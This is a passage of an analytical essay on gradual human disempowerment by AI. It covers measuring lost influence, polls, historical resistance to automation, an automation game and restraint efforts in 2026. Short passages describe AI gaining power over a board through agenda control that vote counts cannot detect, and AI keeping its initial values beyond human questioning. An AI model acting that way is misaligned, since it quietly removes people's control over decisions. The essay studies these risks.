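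*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem about measures of AI use in general. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may have lost control of her work, or she may just be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing users, and testing overseers by sending them cases they should reject. If the bank planted 50 bad loans and the employee caught ten, her approval would be worth little. A commenter replied that such tests would find predictable mistakes but miss institutional ones, such as a firm ignoring a fault it has found for fear of being sued.

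Moon and Boudreaux propose counting who has the power to settle a question. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle the question, and it is minimal if losing any one member would make it fail. A board of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, since any three directors form one. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions would be entirely human. Six would include one AI, and three would include both, because the two AI systems together would need only one human vote to win.

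AI could gain power over a board while all five directors remained human, by choosing which proposals reached them. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and observers could not detect it by counting the board's votes. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so observers would have to record who belonged to the coalition as well as how small it was.

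They also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. This comes closest to testing whether the loss of influence is permanent. A power company, for example, could switch off its forecasting software for one night a year and see whether the staff coped. The test would give a yes-or-no result, which people find hard to ignore.

Other projects measure related things. CIP's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, repeated every two months, that asks, among other things, whether people are turning to AI for personal guidance. The survey can track habits, but people with distorted beliefs may report that all is well. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would track differences in power among those who shape AI, which is more relevant to power concentration than to AI replacing humans.

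The most ambitious plan is a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that Deger Turan was working on one with others. Turan helped write the original paper and runs Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The index's developers would need to define what a group of people wants and estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. The indexes Metaculus lists cover the spread of AI, readiness for very capable AI and threats to American democracy, but not disempowerment.

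Any single index would also have to combine different kinds of influence. If people kept most of their influence over the economy and the state but lost nearly all of it over culture, the average could still be high. Anyone who thinks culture shapes what people want from the other two would find that average very misleading. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, raises two further difficulties. Officials who have to meet a target may improve the number without improving anything else, for instance by hiring more people to approve things. And a government that gains from its citizens' weakness may not want an accurate figure.

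Duvenaud is also trying to avoid fixed indicators. He and several colleagues are training a language model only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930, and testing how well it predicts later newspaper headlines. If the method works on the past, they can use it to ask today's models about the 2030s. Keeping later knowledge out of the old text is hard. Even the choice of questions can leak information, because people mostly ask about wars that took place. A model that predicted the 1940s well might still do badly at predicting a future in which people mattered less than ever before.

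### Small harms and visible emergencies

Even good figures do not help people notice a gradual loss of influence if nobody puts them together. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, in which a very capable system causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" ones, in which AI causes many lesser harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms weaken society and worsen one another until a shock that society would once have survived brings it down.

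Some invented numbers show why this is hard to see. Suppose a society depends on five independent systems, and each has a 98% chance of withstanding a serious shock. The chance that all five hold is 0.98^5, or about 90%. If each system's chance drops to 90%, the chance that all five hold drops to 0.9^5, or about 59%. A regulator who watches only one of the systems, such as the banks, sees a slight weakening, while the chance that at least one system fails has risen from about 10% to 41%. Real systems would not be independent, and according to Kasirzadeh, failure in one makes failure in the others more likely.

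Her story, unlike gradual disempowerment, ends in a collapse that everybody would notice, though perhaps too late. The managers of a power company that can't run its grid without AI may never face such a moment, because the power stays on.

Governments may also be too busy to look. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible emergencies crowd out slow losses in three steps:

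1. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make dramatic, short-term problems seem more urgent than slow ones.
2. Institutions spend their money and experts on one emergency after another. Analysts who study long-term risks leave or move to crisis work, until nobody can do without the AI.
3. The AI goes on applying the values it received at the start, and the institutions no longer have the ability to question them.

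In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Formal rights to challenge AI decisions, with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo therefore recommends setting budgets for long-term work that cannot be diverted to emergencies, and requiring people to always deliberate on some decisions themselves, even though this is slower.

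The dates come from Sahoo's equations, not from the record of any real government, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. Sahoo also says the loss would be irreversible by the time it became visible. If so, a lack of visible evidence could never count against the theory.

Governments have sometimes dealt with slow, invisible problems. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later countries agreed on a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible. Describing the gradual thinning as a hole helped, because a hole sounds like something that is either there or not. An emergency can also expose a slow loss. If a software failure left a city dark for a week because no one knew how to run the grid by hand, residents would learn more about how much control people had lost than they would from any index.

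The danger has also been publicly discussed. The October 2026 CBS News article quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The Decoder's *Study warns* had already covered the original paper for the technology press, and RAND has published its model. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. These facts count against any version of the argument in which nobody sees the change coming.

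People may know that they could gradually lose influence without knowing whether it is happening in their own town hall. They might be able to find out by asking an honest AI adviser. If not, a council could plant some bad applications among those its officials are asked to approve and count how many they catch. The test would take a few weeks, and the council could run it before anyone agreed on an index.

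## Would people resist, and could resistance work?

A council that caught its officials approving bad applications would still have to act. People might object to losing influence without changing anything. Widespread dislike can fail to stop a technology, though a few thousand well-placed workers can sometimes hold up one that their neighbours barely notice. Jedlička expects conflict over AI but leaves open who would win.

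### How many people object

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a survey of 2,140 adults that the polling centre AP-NORC ran in late September, 64% said this, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Worry has also grown. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, though the pollsters had changed the wording slightly (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% of people were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. The 38% is probably a better guide to who might act than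 the combined 73%, since it is easy to say you are "somewhat concerned" about a danger that the pollster has just named.

Few of these questions are about gradual replacement. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. People who fear such misuse may still be glad to let AI do ordinary work for them, such as their accounts.

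Voters seem to prefer rules to a ban. The same poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% preferred candidates who favoured stricter limits on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It is less clear whom they would trust to do this, because 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

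Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In China 83% of people were excited, compared with 36% in Australia. But people can be excited about AI products and still fear for jobs. In South Korea 74% were excited, yet 55% expected AI to make the job market worse and only 14% expected it to improve.

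Attitudes to AI also vary much less between countries than within them. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and the loss of jobs to AI. Only 5–7% of the variation was between countries. Even an enthusiastic country therefore has many potential opponents of AI, though its government may not let them organise.

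### Worried people who keep using it

AI use rose along with concern. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In a Gallup survey of 37 countries for Microsoft, 68% of daily users in the United States were worried about AI, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

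In most of those countries, people who used AI more often trusted it more and felt better about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes a Gallup scientist who says the survey cannot show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust AI use it more. If using AI reassures people, opposition could fade as AI spreads. The American figures show little sign of that so far.

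People who use AI can still be sincere when they tell pollsters they worry about it. A translator who refuses to use AI loses customers to translators who use it, and her refusal doesn't slow AI's progress. She can use it every day and, without contradicting herself, vote for a law that restricts everyone's use of it. Her vote may change, though, once her business depends on the software and the law would cost her money.

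Polls about AI rarely mention a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes one exception, a Politico poll about data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Support for a new one nearby was 37%, but fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to electricity bills and to 12% if it added $50. So people turn against AI when it costs them money. But nobody asked what they would pay to slow it down, and if AI made most things cheaper, slowing it down would mean paying more.

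### What happened to earlier resistance

From 1811, the Luddites, skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North, broke machines that let employers make cheaper goods with less skilled labour. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a while, but the industry went on mechanising. The Luddites had strong local support, but most had no vote, unions were illegal, and the machines were very valuable to their owners.

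Farm labourers were less skilled and less organised, yet they did better. In the Swing Riots of 1830–31 they destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The courts hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in 1969 that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. The machines had saved farmers little money, because winter labour was cheap and local taxpayers, including farmers, had to support unemployed labourers. The riots may also have affected politics. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the unrest were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act that followed gave more men the vote, though not the labourers.

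The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days. Under the agreement that ended it, studios may not treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it. The writers won because studios could not yet make scripts without them, and because actors joined the strike in July. The studios also bargained as a group, so none had to fear that a rival would get easier terms. The agreement didn't guarantee anyone work. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mainly because studios were making fewer programmes.

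Societies have also given up whole technologies. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a completed nuclear power station, and it has never run. Austria could manage without it by burning other fuels and buying electricity from its neighbours. Heritable genome editing, which changes the genes a child will pass on, is another example. A 2020 review found that 75 countries prohibited using it to start a pregnancy, some with exceptions. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used it for that purpose, a court sent him to prison for three years. Few parents need the technique, and a country that bans it does not fall behind in trade or war.

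These limits lasted longest where people gave up little by accepting them. If AI becomes as productive as the competition argument assumes, people would give up a lot by limiting it, as with the machines the Luddites broke and unlike with the threshers.

### An automation game

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when rivals can hold back from something profitable. Two players, A and B, each decide whether to automate.

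| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If they play once, each does better by automating, no matter what the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't automate, and 2 instead of 1 if the other does. So both automate and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the games people played with AI partners.

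Now suppose they play round after round, and each gives the next round a weight *w* compared with the present one. A weight of 0.8 means that a point next round is worth 0.8 points now. Suppose also that if either player automates, the other does so from the next round on. The totals are

holding back throughout: 3 / (1 − *w*)

automating now: 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*).

Holding back is worth at least as much as automating when *w* is 1/2 or more. At 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and automating 12. At 0.3, holding back is worth about 4.3 and automating about 4.9, so restraint breaks down.

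If one round's lead is permanent, however, the threat of retaliation no longer deters a player from automating first, because the other player can never catch up. The first to automate gets 4 in every round, for a total of 4 / (1 − *w*), which is more than 3 / (1 − *w*) however patient the players are.

Real leads often fall between these extremes. If the lead lasts *k* rounds before the other player catches up, restraint can survive only if *w*^*k* is at least 1/2. A two-round lead requires a weight of about 0.71, and a ten-round lead requires about 0.93. The same calculation applies to cheating that goes undetected for *k* rounds, so an agreement is much easier to keep if inspectors can quickly see who has broken it.

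Even patient players may fail to hold back, since each will automate if it expects the other to. The game also leaves out everyone except the players. It assumes that both sides do better if both hold back than if both automate, but two companies that both replaced their staff might each make more money than before. They would then have no dilemma, and only workers, customers or voters would have a reason to stop them.

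### Firms can be fined, but states mostly cannot

A company's lead in automation is usually temporary, because rivals can buy similar software. A government can also change the payoffs. In the game, a penalty of more than one point for automating makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. The writers' agreement worked similarly because it applied to all the major studios at once.

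States have no government above them to impose a penalty, and they may fear that a rival's lead in AI would become a permanent military advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump resisted because he thought China would gain. Voters seem to worry more about losing control of AI than about losing to China. Eight in ten Americans thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of the government competing with China.

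Davidson is confident that a few leaders could keep a bargain, which is more plausible if leads are short than if one side could win permanently. Governments do not know which is the case, and a government that merely suspects a permanent lead is possible has a reason to move first.

### Strikes and revolts without workers

Strikers have power because an employer loses money without them. In 1981 more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers lost their jobs after an illegal strike. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept enough planes flying for President Reagan to refuse the strikers' demands. AI systems that could do strikers' jobs would let any employer keep operating and refuse their demands too.

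This need not happen steadily. When a job is mostly automated but still requires people for some tasks, those workers can stop the whole operation. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they later won raises pay by 62% over six years, keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports and requires employers to add jobs when they bring in some types of new machinery. Workers' leverage may increase before it disappears, much as wages do in some of the economists' models. But each success gives employers a stronger reason to automate the last human tasks.

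Revolts also depend on how soldiers and police respond. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government or end an occupation. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, and that campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would not change sides. No government has such a force yet, so people who expect to need soldiers or police to defect have a reason to oppose fully automated armies and police early.

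Duvenaud thinks even democratic governments would act against protesters. He told Wiblin that if 30–40% of people had their days free, a state that let them all agitate as effectively as they can today would collapse. His argument assumes that people without work become activists. But in the classic study of unemployment, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people in the Austrian village of Marienthal took less part in politics after the textile factory closed around 1930, even though they had unlimited time. They also borrowed about half as many library books. Those villagers were poor and demoralised, though, so people on a comfortable state income might behave differently.

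Spain is a closer test. Its unemployment rate passed 26% in 2013, after huge protests in city squares. In 2015 the government introduced heavy fines for some kinds of protest, which critics called a gag law. Elections continued, however, and a party that grew out of the protests later joined the government. Duvenaud was right to expect restrictions, but mass unemployment did not make democracy unworkable. But Spain still needed three-quarters of its workforce, and a state that needed no workers would risk less by responding more harshly.

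He also expects politicians to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because they will have no workable way to slow automation. As evidence, he says no one ever had a referendum on building nuclear weapons. But the Swiss voted in 1962 on whether to ban them, and about 65% rejected the ban. The vote counts against his claim that voters never get to decide such things, though it also gives little reason to expect them to choose restraint.

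### Attempts at restraint in late 2026

Some of the strongest recent moves to slow AI have come from AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals have not promised to wait.

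On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. In the automation game, cheating goes unnoticed for more rounds if companies can manipulate the measure.

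Governments have promised less. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call is not yet binding and sets no deadlines or common limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reports that two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, though they do not yet have to comply.

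Nearly all these efforts target AI that is dangerous or far more capable than people. They would do little about substitution, which only requires a machine to be about as good as a person and cheaper. Even if every laboratory accepted OpenAI's limits, the freight company could still replace its dispatchers with AI.

Laws that reserve particular roles for people are more relevant. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork. China's rules on companion chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, restrict a product more than they protect a human job. Laws that protect human roles are easiest to pass where the profession is already organised and customers can see the danger. They would be harder to pass for roles that don't require a licence, such as dispatcher or friend.

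Street protests have been small compared with the numbers in the polls. A photograph in Ortutay and Sanders's article shows what the caption calls "a small group" outside New York City Hall before a hearing on AI safety in October 2026. Data centres have drawn more determined opposition and featured in major races before the midterm elections. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted about $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. People in these campaigns often care more about electricity, water or noise than about who will run the world, but they can slow AI anyway. The effect may be temporary, since a delayed project can still go ahead and a blocked one can move to another county.

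### What would show that resistance is working

More polls showing concern would add little evidence about whether people would resist, because Americans have become more worried about AI while also using it more. A more useful poll would include the cost of limiting AI, for instance by asking whether people would still limit it in hospitals if their insurance then cost $50 a month more. If most people said yes, politicians could expect support for limits even when voters had to pay for them.

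Researchers could also compare places with and without a rule. If the Illinois law works, people there should still be seeing human therapists several years from now, while people in similar states increasingly turn to machines. If people in Illinois use general chatbots for therapy instead, the law will have protected the title of therapist more than the human role. Among AI companies, better evidence would be a pause that rivals match even though they lose customers by doing so. One company's delay is weak evidence, especially if the others use the time to catch up.

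The hardest test of a limit is whether it lasts after the people who won it lose their leverage. The dockworkers' contract expires in September 2030. If machines can run a port alone by then, a strike would no longer close it. If the ban on full automation still survives the next negotiation, the dockworkers will have kept a role even though their work is no longer needed.
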